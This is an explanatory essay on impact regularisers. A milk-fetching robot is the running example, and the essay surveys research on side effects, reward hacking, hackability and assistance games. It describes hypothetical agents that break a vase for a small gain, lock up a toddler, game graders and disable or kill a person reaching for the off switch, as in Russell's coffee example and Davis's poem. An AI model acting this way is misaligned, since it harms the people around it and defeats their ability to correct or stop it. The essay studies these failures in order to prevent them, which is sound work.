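# Impact regularisers: making a simple task reward safe, with a milk-fetching robot as the example

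## The milk-fetching robot and its simple reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns, largely by trial and error, to get the highest numerical score it can. Engineers choose what earns points, and the system's behaviour follows from that choice, including behaviour nobody anticipated. A robot that earns points only for finishing a job may damage whatever stands in its way, because the damage doesn't lower its score. Impact regularisers, one family of remedies, subtract a penalty from the score when the robot changes the world more than the job requires.

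### One robot, one kitchen

The robot works in a kitchen. Its owner is sitting at the table and wants some milk from the fridge across the room. A vase stands on the floor directly between the table and the fridge.

The robot is the *agent*, meaning that it chooses what to do. The *state* is a description of the kitchen at one moment, including where the robot is, where the milk is, and whether the vase is whole. At each moment the agent observes the state and takes an *action*, such as moving one step to the left or closing its gripper, and the kitchen enters a new state. The agent receives a *reward*, a single number, with each action. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state the agent might encounter. The *optimal policy* gives the agent the largest total reward from start to finish.

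The engineer's reward has two terms. Delivered milk earns 10, and each step the robot takes costs 0.1, which keeps it from dawdling. Standing still costs nothing. Three plans are open to the robot:

| Plan | Steps | Milk | Vase | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | delivered | broken | 10 − 1.0 = 9.0 |
| Careful route | 14 | delivered | whole | 10 − 1.4 = 8.6 |
| Staying put | 0 | still in the fridge | whole | 0 |

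The optimal policy takes the short route and breaks the vase, for a gain of 0.4. Most owners would wait four more steps to keep a vase, but the engineer never put that preference into the reward.

The vase is part of the state, and the robot's cameras may track it perfectly, but the reward doesn't include it, so a whole vase and a broken one both contribute zero. The totals would still be 9.0 and 8.6 if the object were an irreplaceable heirloom or a plastic jug. Raising the reward for the milk to 1,000 points wouldn't help, because both routes deliver it and the short route would still lead by 0.4. Without the step penalty, the two routes would tie at 10, and the vase's survival would depend on chance. If the detour were only one step longer, the short route would lead by 0.1, which is enough for the robot to choose it. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which gave the problem its usual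 form, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) warned that an agent with such an objective might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage for the task at hand".

More training does not help, because a half-trained robot may go round the vase by luck but will stop doing so with practice. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built much the same choice into a small grid of cells. Their agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal and lost 1 per step. The shortest path pushed a box into a corner, where it stuck for good, while a longer path left the box movable. A second score, hidden from the agent, deducted 10 points for a box in a corner. The researchers ran two learning algorithms on this world and on others with a similar gap between the visible reward and the hidden score. Both algorithms learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the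 hidden score. The researchers had expected this, since neither algorithm had any mechanism for dealing with what the reward left out.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the point about malice with coffee instead of milk, in a debate quoted in the online essay *Fetch The Coffee!* He imagined an agent whose only reward comes from fetching coffee, a person who might switch it off, and a button that disables the person. The optimal policy is to press the button, and Russell wrote that this involves "no hatred, no desire for power", only the reward for coffee. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, answered that people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would hardly be "ridiculously stupid" enough to give it such an objective with no safeguards.

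### Why engineers write rewards like this

LeCun's reply conflates the simple objective with the missing safeguards. The simple objective is ordinary engineering practice. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) describes robot arms from the company Physical Intelligence that fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Their reward is −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a successful attempt, and a large negative number at the end of a failed one. A person decides which attempts succeeded. Apart from the choice of zero point, this is the milk reward, which favours doing the job and doing it quickly. Robots trained with it made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. The formula has no term for a cup that the arm knocks off the counter while making a good espresso, so the reward penalises this only if the person judging the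 attempt fails it.

These robots do have safeguards outside the reward. Amin and colleagues started from tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations and let human operators step in to correct mistakes. A robot that has mostly copied people will presumably avoid smashing things, as people do. The kitchen robot hasn't learned from people. It searches all its plans for the one with the highest total, so it tests the reward more harshly than the espresso-making robots are likely to this year.

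A reward of this type is *instruction-like*. Like the phrase "Fetch the milk", a formula with a term for milk and a term for time specifies one result and leaves out the rest. The similarity is in the content, so the robot need not understand English. *Fetch The Coffee!* lists some of what the phrase leaves open: whose coffee, how much, by what path, how near is near enough, and whether to bring sugar too. The builders of a single-purpose fetching machine settle most of this in advance, through the machine's construction and the exact test for "delivered". They can do so because these questions all concern the coffee, whereas the list of what may happen to everything else in the room is much longer.

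Engineers have good reasons to stop at the short reward. The milk reward takes a minute to write, and anyone can check it by looking at the table. It is also easy to correct. If the engineer had typed a step cost of 1 instead of 0.1, the short route would total 0 and the careful route −4, so the robot would gain nothing by leaving its spot. An engineer who found it standing idle would have two numbers to inspect. With two hundred terms in the reward, the same idleness could come from any one of them or from several together.

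The agent also pursues any extra reward terms for their own sake. A chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may capture pieces and still lose the game, so the usual advice is to reward winning and leave the method to the program. This advice works for chess because the program's moves affect nothing outside the game, but a robot fetching milk can break the vase or disturb other things in the kitchen, depending on the method it chooses.

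### What counts as a side effect

A *side effect* is a change that the robot causes but its task does not require. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, similarly defines it as a disruption of the environment that is unnecessary for the agent's objective. In Krakovna's examples, a robot carrying boxes causes a side effect when it bumps into a vase and breaks it, because it could have gone around. A robot cooking an omelette does not cause one when it breaks eggs, because it has to break them. Both breakages are irreversible and change the environment, but they differ in whether the robot could have done its task without them.

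In the milk-fetching example, the open fridge door and the missing carton are effects the task needs. The broken vase is a side effect, because the careful route delivers the same milk and leaves the vase standing.

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar define negative side effects more broadly in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*. They include any undesired effect that occurs in addition to the intended ones, even if it is unavoidable. Their example is a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians when every road to its destination has puddles. If the vase blocked the only way to the fridge, they would still call breaking it a negative side effect. Under the narrower definition, the breakage would be a necessary part of fetching the milk, and the owner would have to decide whether the milk was worth it. The disagreement is partly about wording, but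 the narrower definition leaves a gap, because a robot that avoids every unnecessary change may still make a harmful one that the task requires.

Many side effects are harmless, such as the robot warming the air a little or leaving faint tracks on the floor, and some are even welcome. But Amodei and colleagues give a reason to expect harmful ones to dominate: people have already arranged their surroundings roughly as they like them, so a careless change is more likely to spoil something than to improve it. This argument seems right for a tidy kitchen, but it is weaker for a room already in a bad state, where a random change has less to spoil.

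*Reward hacking* looks similar to the vase case but has a different cause. It means collecting the reward without doing the job the engineer had in mind. If a camera decides whether milk has arrived, a robot that sets an empty carton in front of the lens has hacked its reward. *Social Impact*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the example of a delivery robot that puts all the mail in the garbage so that no undelivered mail remains. In the vase case the owner does get the milk, so a stricter test for "delivered" would rule out the empty carton but would not protect the vase.

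For software agents, a check that catches missing or incorrect work can easily miss unrequested changes. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) examines the programs that grade two sets of test tasks for agents that operate apps and web forms. Some reinforcement learning methods use these programs' verdicts as rewards. Abrich edited correct runs by hand to leave work undone, enter wrong values, or add a change that nobody had requested. One task asks for payment requests to coworkers who still owe their share of a dinner. The correct run sends three requests, but a run that sent one of them twice also passed and would have earned the full reward. The form grader, when it ran once after submission, passed all 36 runs that had filled in an extra field. Abrich confirmed no case in which a grader wrongly passed a run with missing or incorrect work.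 This contrast partly reflects where Abrich looked for errors, because the edits were designed after reading the graders' source code. The counts also do not measure how often agents actually make such changes.

The duplicate request earns exactly what the correct run earns, so training would neither encourage nor discourage it. Breaking the vase, however, earns 0.4 more than sparing it, so training would push the robot towards breaking it. Leaving something out of the reward is therefore harmless to it only if the robot gains nothing by damaging it.

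The milk-fetching robot's breakage can also be confused with an accident during learning. A robot that has not yet learned how far its arm reaches may knock over the vase while practising, even if its reward heavily penalises broken vases. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that tries out mopping strategies and puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet. In such cases the objective may be correct, and the harm comes from actions the robot tries before it has learned their effects. The milk-fetching robot causes breakage even though it has finished learning and can predict exactly what will happen.

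### The vases nobody listed

The obvious repair is to penalise the robot for breaking the vase. A 5-point penalty lowers the short route's score to 4.0, while the careful route keeps its 8.6. Any penalty above 0.4 would make the careful route score higher. Amodei and colleagues considered this repair in 2016, using the example of a robot that moves a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. They granted that it works for a vase someone has thought of, but doubted that a designer could find and penalise all the "many different kinds of 'vase'", such as an electrical socket the robot might short out or walls it might damage. They argued that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to the others. The designer meant something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints", but the formula leaves out those constraints.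 Leike and colleagues later called the attempt to write them all out "labor-intensive and brittle".

Household robots support this point. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, spreading the mess through the house. In South Korea, another vacuum cleaner mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and caught it. This second danger became known only after the machines went on sale in Asia, because the designers had tested them in homes where people did not lie on the floor. Designing the reward more carefully would not have alerted them to a situation they had never seen.

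A reward needs to specify even known hazards explicitly. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot arm carries a knife through a kitchen that contains a stove and a cat, and learns what matters from a person's answers to ten queries. When the initial reward left the cat underspecified, a standard learning method's top-ranked paths after all ten answers still took the knife much closer to the cat than those of a better-informed method.

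Fixing one omission can also leave a related one in place. Abrich added a count to the tests for the dinner task and to those for a task that queues songs, and the new tests caught every duplicate. Abrich then ran them on 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had passed. In one of these, the agent had queued the right songs but also started playing the music, which nobody had requested, and the new tests passed that run too.

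Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) write in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that a reward has to discourage undesired outcomes as well as score the task. An impact penalty tries to do this without listing those outcomes, by penalising the robot for change in general. A more ambitious approach is to list them all and reward the robot for everything people value.

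## A reward for everything people value, and the extreme actions it can invite

An all-values reward is meant to score everything people care about in the outcome, whoever or whatever causes it. In the kitchen, it would keep the terms for milk and steps and add terms for the vase, the cat, the owner's peace and quiet, and a great many other things. The vase term would penalise the robot for a broken vase even if the cat knocked it over, because the owner wants the vase intact. Such a reward reflects what people care about much better than a reward for milk alone. But because the robot's reward also depends on what others do, the robot can gain by controlling everyone else in the house.

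### The toddler and the locked door

The case for expecting extreme actions from such a robot rests on five premises:

1. An all-values reward scores bad outcomes whoever causes them.
2. A household always carries some risk of bad outcomes.
3. The robot therefore gains by removing the risk.
4. Some ways of removing it are drastic.
5. The reward rules out the drastic ways only if every relevant term is present and well weighted.

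Now put a toddler in the kitchen. While the robot works, the child has a 30% chance of a mishap, such as a fall or a burn, which the reward scores at −20. The expected cost is 0.3 × 20, or 6 points. The robot can accept that cost, or it can first lock the child in a safe, empty room, which takes 5 more steps and removes the risk. Let *w* be the number of points the reward deducts for confining a child. The vase term keeps the robot off the short route, which leaves these plans:

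| Plan | Steps | Task reward | Expected mishap | Confinement | All-values total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful route | 14 | 8.6 | −6 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Careful route after locking the door | 19 | 8.1 | 0 | −*w* | 8.1 − *w* |
| Staying put | 0 | 0 | −6 | 0 | −6 |

The robot locks the door unless *w* exceeds 5.5. If the engineer forgot about confinement, *w* is 0 and locking the door scores much higher than leaving it unlocked. Under the task reward alone, locking the door only wastes 5 steps, which lowers the reward from 8.6 to 8.1, so the robot leaves the child free but doesn't protect the child from any coming mishap.

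The robot can have a reason to lock the door even when nobody wants milk. Locking it then scores −0.5 − *w* and doing nothing scores −6, so the threshold is still 5.5. Many parents would think −100 a fairer score for a bad burn than −20, but that change raises the threshold to 29.5. A reward that gives more weight to the child's safety therefore has to weigh the child's freedom more accurately.

Milder remedies do help. Suppose the robot could instead close a stair gate with 3 extra steps, which would cut the risk to 5% and barely restrict the child. That plan scores 8.6 − 0.3 − 1.0 = 7.3, and the lock now beats it only if *w* is below 0.8. The argument therefore needs drastic remedies to score higher than mild ones, and in a house with good gates, even a rather poor guess at *w* would be enough to stop the robot choosing the lock. If *w* is 0, the robot still chooses the lock because it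 removes the remaining 5% risk.

### Terms left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a simple model to work out what happens to the things a reward omits. In the model, a state of the world is a list of *L* attributes that a person cares about, and the person's utility *U* increases with each attribute. Resources are limited, so only states that satisfy a constraint *C* ≤ 0 are possible, and *C* also increases with each attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The robot's reward depends on only *J* of the attributes, where *J* < *L*, and increases with each of those.

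Their first theorem is that if a robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its reward ends at its lowest value. To prove this, suppose the robot settled while a missing attribute was still above its lowest value. Lowering that attribute slightly would free resources that the robot could use to increase an attribute in its reward. That would raise its score, so it would not have settled yet.

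This does not always harm the person, but the second theorem gives a condition under which it does. Suppose that, for any level of utility, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. Then optimising the reward eventually drives utility below any chosen level, provided a missing attribute can fall low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrated this with a recommender system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. When the reward covered revenue and engagement, total utility rose for a while, levelled off and then fell. Rewarding any other pair of attributes also ended in a loss.

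The first theorem predicts that the kitchen robot will lock the child in a room. Its reward has terms for milk, vases and the child's safety but none for the child's freedom, so optimising it reduces that freedom to its minimum.

The theorems' assumptions don't fit the task reward, even though it leaves out everything except milk and so looks more exposed to their results. The theorems assume that more of whatever is scored always raises the reward, but the milk reward is flat once one carton is on the table. They also assume that every attribute competes with every other for resources, and taking away a toddler's freedom doesn't normally produce milk. The theorems would become relevant again if the robot earned 10 points for each carton with no upper limit, because it would eventually gain by taking space the child uses, such as a bedroom, to store more milk.

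In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth found the second theorem too weak in one respect and too strong in another. Suppose utility is *x* + *y*, where neither feature can fall below 0 and 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. A robot that maximises *x* alone ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at 0. Utility falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the world started at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if it started at (2, 2). The theorem therefore doesn't show that people end up worse off than they began. It also excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, which seems odd.

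Neth proposed a different condition, which requires that some feature missing from the reward is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. If that holds, a robot that optimises the reward for long enough leaves people worse off than if it had done nothing. Most parents would accept the condition for a child's freedom if the door stayed locked permanently, but they might not if it were locked only for the few minutes it takes to fetch milk, since many already use playpens.

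The same model also provides an argument for impact penalties. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered a robot that leaves every attribute its reward doesn't mention unchanged. Its reward is the person's own utility, calculated with those attributes held at their starting values. In every state this robot can reach, the reward and the utility are equal, so raising one raises the other. Even if nobody thought of the child's freedom in advance, the robot can't lock the door, because that would reduce the child's freedom.

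This strong result depends on the strong assumption that the robot can hold constant a large set of attributes nobody has named. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expected this to remain hard to build robustly. Another difficulty is how much the robot would need to know about people's values to do it. Taken literally, holding the attributes constant would also mean stopping the child from changing anything, so a usable version has to compare the world with what would have happened anyway.

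### Terms present but wrong

A reward that includes everything a person values can still get the trade-offs wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied rewards that rise with every attribute the person cares about and err only in how they trade one against another. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. They proved that when the set of possible states is bounded, some such reward will drive the world to an outcome of low value if and only if some efficient state has that low value. In their example, a restaurant agent's reward rises with both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction, but it is highest with the most meals and no satisfaction.

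The locked room is an efficient state of this kind, because giving the child any more freedom would reduce safety. With a confinement weight of 3, the reward includes the right term, but the robot still locks the door. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem shows that such rewards exist, but not how likely an engineer is to write one. That depends partly on the size of the rare, very large errors. According to results reviewed in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), choosing the highest-scoring options keeps helping if extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors in the score. As extreme errors become more common, it stops helping and eventually does harm, because most of the top options score highly because of errors.

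In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked when it is safe to optimise a simplified reward. They call two rewards *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. This covers more than the trick with the empty carton. In their example, a person wants three rooms cleaned and cares about them equally. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe by this test, but a reward for the attic alone is not, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, and the person prefers the two rooms.

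Their main theorem is that almost no simplification passes the test once the robot may choose its actions at random, as the kitchen example illustrates. Without the toddler, a true reward that includes the 5-point vase penalty gives the careful route 8.6, the short route 4.0 and staying put 0. A reward for milk with no step cost gives them 10, 10 and 0. It ties the two routes but never reverses an order, so the pair is unhackable among these plans. But the robot could also choose its plan at random, taking the careful route 99 times in 100 and otherwise staying put. The milk-only reward gives this policy 9.9 on average, which is less than the short route's 10, while the true reward gives it about 8.5, which is far more than the short route's 4.0. The two rewards therefore rank these policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues proved that when random policies are available, two rewards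 are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value.

This result is a problem for simple rewards as much as for flawed all-values rewards, as Skalse and colleagues recognised. A narrow task reward, treated as a stand-in for people's broad values, will always be hackable. They concluded that a reward has to encode broad values or risk being gamed. They thought encoding those values might be intractable and suggested looking at alternatives to optimising a reward.

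Their test is very strict, though. The robot that draws lots is harmless, but its existence is enough to make the milk reward fail, and Skalse and colleagues wrote that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Passing the test does not guarantee safety either. The milk-only reward passes when only the three original plans are considered, yet it still leaves the vase's survival to chance.

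Some small errors in a reward can do disproportionate damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a world with three states. The robot starts in a common state worth 0. It can move from there to a stepping stone worth −1, and then to a goal worth a large number *M*, after which it returns to the common state and must wait a long time before trying again. The robot should head for the goal every time. But suppose the reward wrongly values the stepping stone at *M*/20. The robot then earns more by staying there and collecting *M*/20 at every moment than by collecting *M* occasionally between long waits. If it stays, the person gets −1 at every moment, the lowest average possible in this world.

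Marklund and colleagues proved that any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends, however slight, has this effect if *M* is large enough and the waits are long enough. They also showed how this confusion arises when rewards are learned from people's choices. People choose things partly for what they lead to, but a common learning method treats every choice as a sign of what they enjoy now. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there instead of going on to the key.

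The theorem covers only the three-state world, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and the intermediate states that lead to them are easy to maintain. This could happen in a household when a parent shuts the kitchen door while draining a pan of pasta. A reward learned from that choice may assign value to the shut door itself, and a robot can easily keep a door shut. The plain milk reward avoids this problem because it is given only for milk on the table.

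### A correct reward, or a robot that asks

None of these results applies to an all-values reward that is correct. If the right weight on confinement is 12, a reward with that weight scores locking the door at −3.9, and the robot leaves the door open. If the right weight is 2, locking the door only looks extreme, because the parents would, on reflection, want those few minutes of confinement in a safe room. Defenders of the all-values reward can also argue that a robot with a task reward will walk past a toddler reaching for a pan of hot oil, while a robot with their reward will turn the handle away.

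All this is true, but the argument was about rewards that capture almost everything people value. Such a reward needs a separate term to penalise each drastic remedy, such as locking the child up, sedating the child or forbidding anyone to cook. The unlisted vases posed the same problem on a smaller scale. A robot whose task reward omits vases mostly endangers those between it and the fridge, whereas a robot whose all-values reward omits something may sacrifice that thing to lower any risk in the house that the reward does score.

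Current practice gives little reason to expect the weights to be right. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, asked why a delivery drone should lose 10 points for a minute's delay rather than 50, and observed that programmers usually choose such numbers by trial and error. In one experiment they cite, experts needed four attempts on average to write a working reward for a grid of 16 cells. In their own tests, drones delivered disaster aid, crossed a game reserve or carried a defibrillator. Rewards computed from established models, such as the equations ecologists use for predators and prey, did better than rewards the researchers set by hand, but no such model exists for the value of an afternoon of freedom to a toddler.

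It isn't even clear which *w* the engineer should look for. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin pointed out that people value things in several ways, including through their choices, their considered judgments and their dispositions to take pleasure in things. Each of these can suggest a different *w*. For example, a parent may choose to let the child roam, believe that a stricter routine would be better, and enjoy the quiet when the door is shut.

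Stuart Russell proposes letting the machine learn people's values instead of writing them down for it. In a newsletter on Russell's book *Human Compatible*, Rohin Shah set out the book's three principles: the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out unsure what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalised this as the *assistance game*, in which a person and a robot share one reward but only the person knows what it is.

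The robot's uncertainty gives it a reason to ask the parent about *w*. Suppose it thinks *w* is equally likely to be 1 or 8. Compared with leaving the child free, locking the door gains 4.5 points if *w* is 1 and loses 2.5 if *w* is 8. The average gain is 1.0, so a robot that couldn't ask would lock the door. A robot that asks and gets a correct answer locks the door only when *w* is 1, and its average gain is 2.25. Asking is therefore worth 1.25 points, enough to justify walking twelve steps to find the parent. The *off-switch game*, a small assistance game, applies the same reasoning to shutdown. An unsure robot lets a rational person switch it off, because that person will do so only if the robot's plan is bad.

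A robot that is certain *w* is 1 gains nothing by asking, and prefers not to ask if parents sometimes answer wrongly. Ryan Carey showed that a robot with a false belief about the reward may no longer obey an instruction to shut down. In the kitchen, the damaging false belief would be a set of hypotheses in which confinement never matters. A robot with this belief is sure that *w* is 0 and has nothing to ask, so the missing term does the same harm as it would in a written reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, raised the related objection that the robot's uncertainty runs out. Once the robot has learned all it can, it optimises its best estimate just as it would a fixed reward.

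Shah replied that both objections apply only if the robot's beliefs are wrong, since a robot that has learned correctly will by then know what people can't stand. Russell's own reply is that the robot should never completely rule out any hypothesis. Shah thought this could work in principle but might require too much computation. Deference also has a drawback, because a robot that is very unsure what people want can't do much for them.

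*The Specification Trap* (2025) challenges an assumption that all sides of this exchange share, that the person has a single utility function for the robot to estimate. If safety and freedom have no common measure, then *w*, the number the robot is unsure of, doesn't exist. The robot could presumably still ask what to do about the door, but the parent's answer would not be a measurement of *w*.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) examines robots that read a person's actions as deliberate hints. These robots respond more readily to the person and are less prone to overconfidence than robots that infer goals literally, even when their model of the person is inaccurate. This partly answers Carey's objection. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant to learn to work together over many rounds, in an abstract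 game with a shared reward. Assistance games reduce the need for a complete and well-weighted reward in advance, but they require the robot to have a set of hypotheses broad enough to include the values that nobody mentioned.

### Making sure of the milk

A simple reward can also invite extreme actions. So far, the careful route has always delivered the milk. Suppose instead that, with probability *q*, the toddler runs into the robot and spills the milk. The careful route then scores 8.6 − 10*q*, while locking the door first still scores 8.1, so the robot locks the door once *q* exceeds 5%. It confines the child to protect the milk because its reward counts neither mishaps to the child nor the child's freedom.

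The step cost limits this. With milk at 10 points and each step at 0.1, an extra step is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of delivery by more than one percentage point, so the robot will never take more than 100 steps as precautions. If the engineer raises the reward for milk to 1,000, the threshold falls to a hundredth of a percentage point. With no step cost at all, the robot will take any number of extra steps for any improvement in the odds.

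The computer scientist Ernest Davis put this into comic verse in *The Parable of the Robot and the Milk*. Sam Levine sends his new robot to buy a quart of milk five blocks away. The robot remembers Russell's saying that a dead robot can't fetch anything, and reasons that a runaway car or a terrorist might stop it on the way. It cares only about the errand, not about its own survival. So it launches a cyber-attack that freezes every moving device within 500 miles, breaks Levine's neck when he reaches for the off switch, and quickly returns with the milk.

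The poem answers Russell only by exaggeration. The joke seems to be that a machine clever enough to halt all that traffic would have to be remarkably dense to misunderstand a man's request for milk. Russell's side can reply that the robot may understand Levine perfectly well but is rewarded for getting milk, not for acting on what Levine meant. Read literally, the poem is a fair account of the optimal policy for a very capable robot whose reward includes nothing but milk.

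The simple reward does seem to have a real advantage, in that it gives the robot a motive for drastic action less often. The milk robot takes account of the toddler only as an obstacle, and only until the carton is on the table. In a calm kitchen, with *q* below 5%, it leaves the child alone. The all-values robot always has a reason to intervene, because somebody in the house is always at risk of something. But the action itself is limited only by the step cost, which penalises walking and nothing else. Davis's robot could carry out its cyber-attack without taking a step, so it would incur no penalty.

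## Adding an impact penalty to the task reward

An impact penalty reduces the robot's reward for changing its environment in general, not only for taking steps. Amodei and colleagues proposed it in 2016 as an *impact regulariser*, to make a robot prefer less disruptive ways of doing its job. They thought a robot might learn such a penalty by practising many tasks, because a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

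*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) had already proposed a goal of this form for a very powerful AI. It takes a simple goal, such as making paperclips, and subtracts a penalty for changing the world, so that nobody has to list everything the AI must not do. If the penalty works, the AI makes a few more paperclips and leaves everything else alone.

### The formula and the kitchen

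Most proposals fit a general form set out by Lindner and colleagues:

reward = task reward − λ × deviation(state, baseline)

The *task reward* is the engineer's own reward for milk and steps. The *baseline* is a state of the world to compare with the actual one, such as how the kitchen would be now if the robot had stood still. The *deviation measure* is a rule that turns the difference between those two states into a number, the robot's impact. The *penalty weight* λ, which is never negative, sets how many points the robot loses per unit of impact.

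The formula applies at every moment, but the kitchen example only needs a total for each plan. Suppose the impact measure assigns 1 unit to taking the milk out of the fridge and 4 to breaking the vase. The short route then has an impact of 5, the careful route has 1, and staying put has 0.

| Plan | Task reward | Impact | Total at λ = 0.05 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
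| Short route | 9.0 | 5 | 8.75 | 4.0 | −41.0 |
| Careful route | 8.6 | 1 | 8.55 | 7.6 | −1.4 |
| Staying put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The careful route scores higher than the short one when 8.6 − λ is more than 9.0 − 5λ, so when λ is above 0.1. It scores higher than staying put when λ is below 8.6. Between those values, the robot fetches the milk without breaking the vase. If λ is below 0.1, the robot takes the short route and breaks the vase. If λ is above 8.6, it stays put, because the impact measure also counts the change the owner asked for.

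The upper end of this range is 86 times the lower end, so a rough guess at λ would do. At λ = 1, the robot loses 4 points for breaking the vase, or anything else whose breakage measures 4 units, even though nobody wrote a penalty specifically for that object.

The penalty also discourages the robot from locking up the toddler to protect the milk. Without a penalty, the robot gained from locking the door once the chance of a spill exceeded 5%. If the measure counts the confinement as 3 units and ignores spilt milk, then at λ = 1 the robot gains only when that chance exceeds 35%. The cyber-attack in Davis's poem would now incur a large penalty too.

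Armstrong and Levinstein added the condition that the task reward should have a maximum that the system can nearly reach without much difficulty, while the penalty has no maximum. With 10 points for the milk and λ = 1, the robot will never accept more than 10 units of impact. Rewarding it for every carton, without limit, would remove that cap.

### When no weight works

Suppose the robot's impact measure is more sensitive and also registers air currents, faint tracks and slightly warmer floorboards. If these add 99 units to both routes and nothing to staying put, the impacts are 104 for the short route, 100 for the careful route and 0 for staying put. The routes still differ by 4 units, so λ must still exceed 0.1 to protect the vase. But the careful route now scores higher than staying put only if 8.6 − 100λ is above zero, which requires λ below 0.086, so no λ meets both conditions. If an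 engineer starts with a large λ and lowers it, the robot will stay put until λ falls to about 0.0865, then take the short route and break the vase.

Armstrong and Levinstein warned about the obvious way to tune λ, which is to start with a value so large that the AI does nothing and reduce it until the AI does something useful. They pointed out that a million small reductions might change nothing and the next might skip the safe range and lead to dangerous behaviour. If the trivial disturbance in the kitchen is 60 units instead of 99, a safe range exists, but it runs only from 0.1 to 0.141. An engineer who starts at 10 and keeps halving λ will find the robot idle at 0.156 and breaking the vase at 0.078.

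They thought some cases would have no safe range. News that a powerful AI had done something might spread and affect economic policy or the development of other AI systems, so that even its gentlest useful action would have a large impact.

Tuning λ is safer in a simulator than in a real house because no real vase gets broken. It is also fast, since the engineer can try a thousand values overnight. A narrow range of workable values is then mostly a nuisance, provided the simulator resembles the house, but a simulator doesn't help if no value works.

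Experiments on small problems have given more encouraging results. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) tried different penalty weights, λ, in small grid worlds where the agent earned 1 point for finishing its task. They penalised changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals, divided by a measure of its present ability to pursue them. Finishing ended the run, so the agent could no longer pursue any other goal. The full penalty therefore applied, and the agent's total was 1 − λ. As this formula predicts, the agent never finished when λ was above 1. In a world where a crate could get stuck in a corner, this side effect returned when λ was small. Turner and colleagues concluded that a designer can apparently lower λ until the agent becomes effective. In their worlds, a wide range of λ avoided both failures, but Armstrong and Levinstein doubted that this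 would be true in general.

Part of the difficulty is that λ has to convert different kinds of impact, such as a metre of displacement, a degree of temperature or a broken object, into the points the robot gets for fetching milk. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) partly addresses this by dividing the weight on each variable by the range of values the variable can take, so that no variable dominates just because its numbers are large. Even so, its experiments used a λ of 10 for two learning algorithms and 2 for a third.

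The right λ also depends on the size of the task reward. If the engineer doubles every number in the reward, λ has to double to keep the robot's behaviour the same. Raising only the reward for the milk, to 1,000 points, restores a workable range of λ in the kitchen with 99 trivial units, where the robot now takes the careful route for any λ from 0.1 to almost 10. But at λ = 1, the robot would accept nearly 1,000 units of impact for a carton of milk if it had no gentler way to get one.

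A measure with a ceiling fails differently, because it can give both routes the same penalty. If impact can't exceed 100, both routes reach that limit, so the short route keeps its lead of 0.4 at every λ. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the extreme case. Every action slightly affects almost everything, so a measure that counts affected things, regardless of how much each is affected, may give every option the maximum impact score. The penalty then has no effect on what the system chooses.

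### Why penalise change in general

An impact penalty replaces a list of what people value with a penalty on all change, even though change in itself is neither good nor bad. Lindner and colleagues explain this by splitting the ideal reward into one part for the task and another for everything else in the environment. An engineer building a milk-fetching robot can work out the first part fairly easily. The second part includes things the engineer hasn't listed, such as vases, and the penalty roughly approximates it.

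The approximation relies on people having already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point. A robot that knows nothing about vases can therefore avoid a good deal of harm by leaving things as they are.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, give three reasons why the world as it stands fits people's preferences. People have improved it, they continue to improve it, and they evolved to suit it. The last reason covers things nobody arranged, such as the level of oxygen in the kitchen. A robot that altered that level would do great harm.

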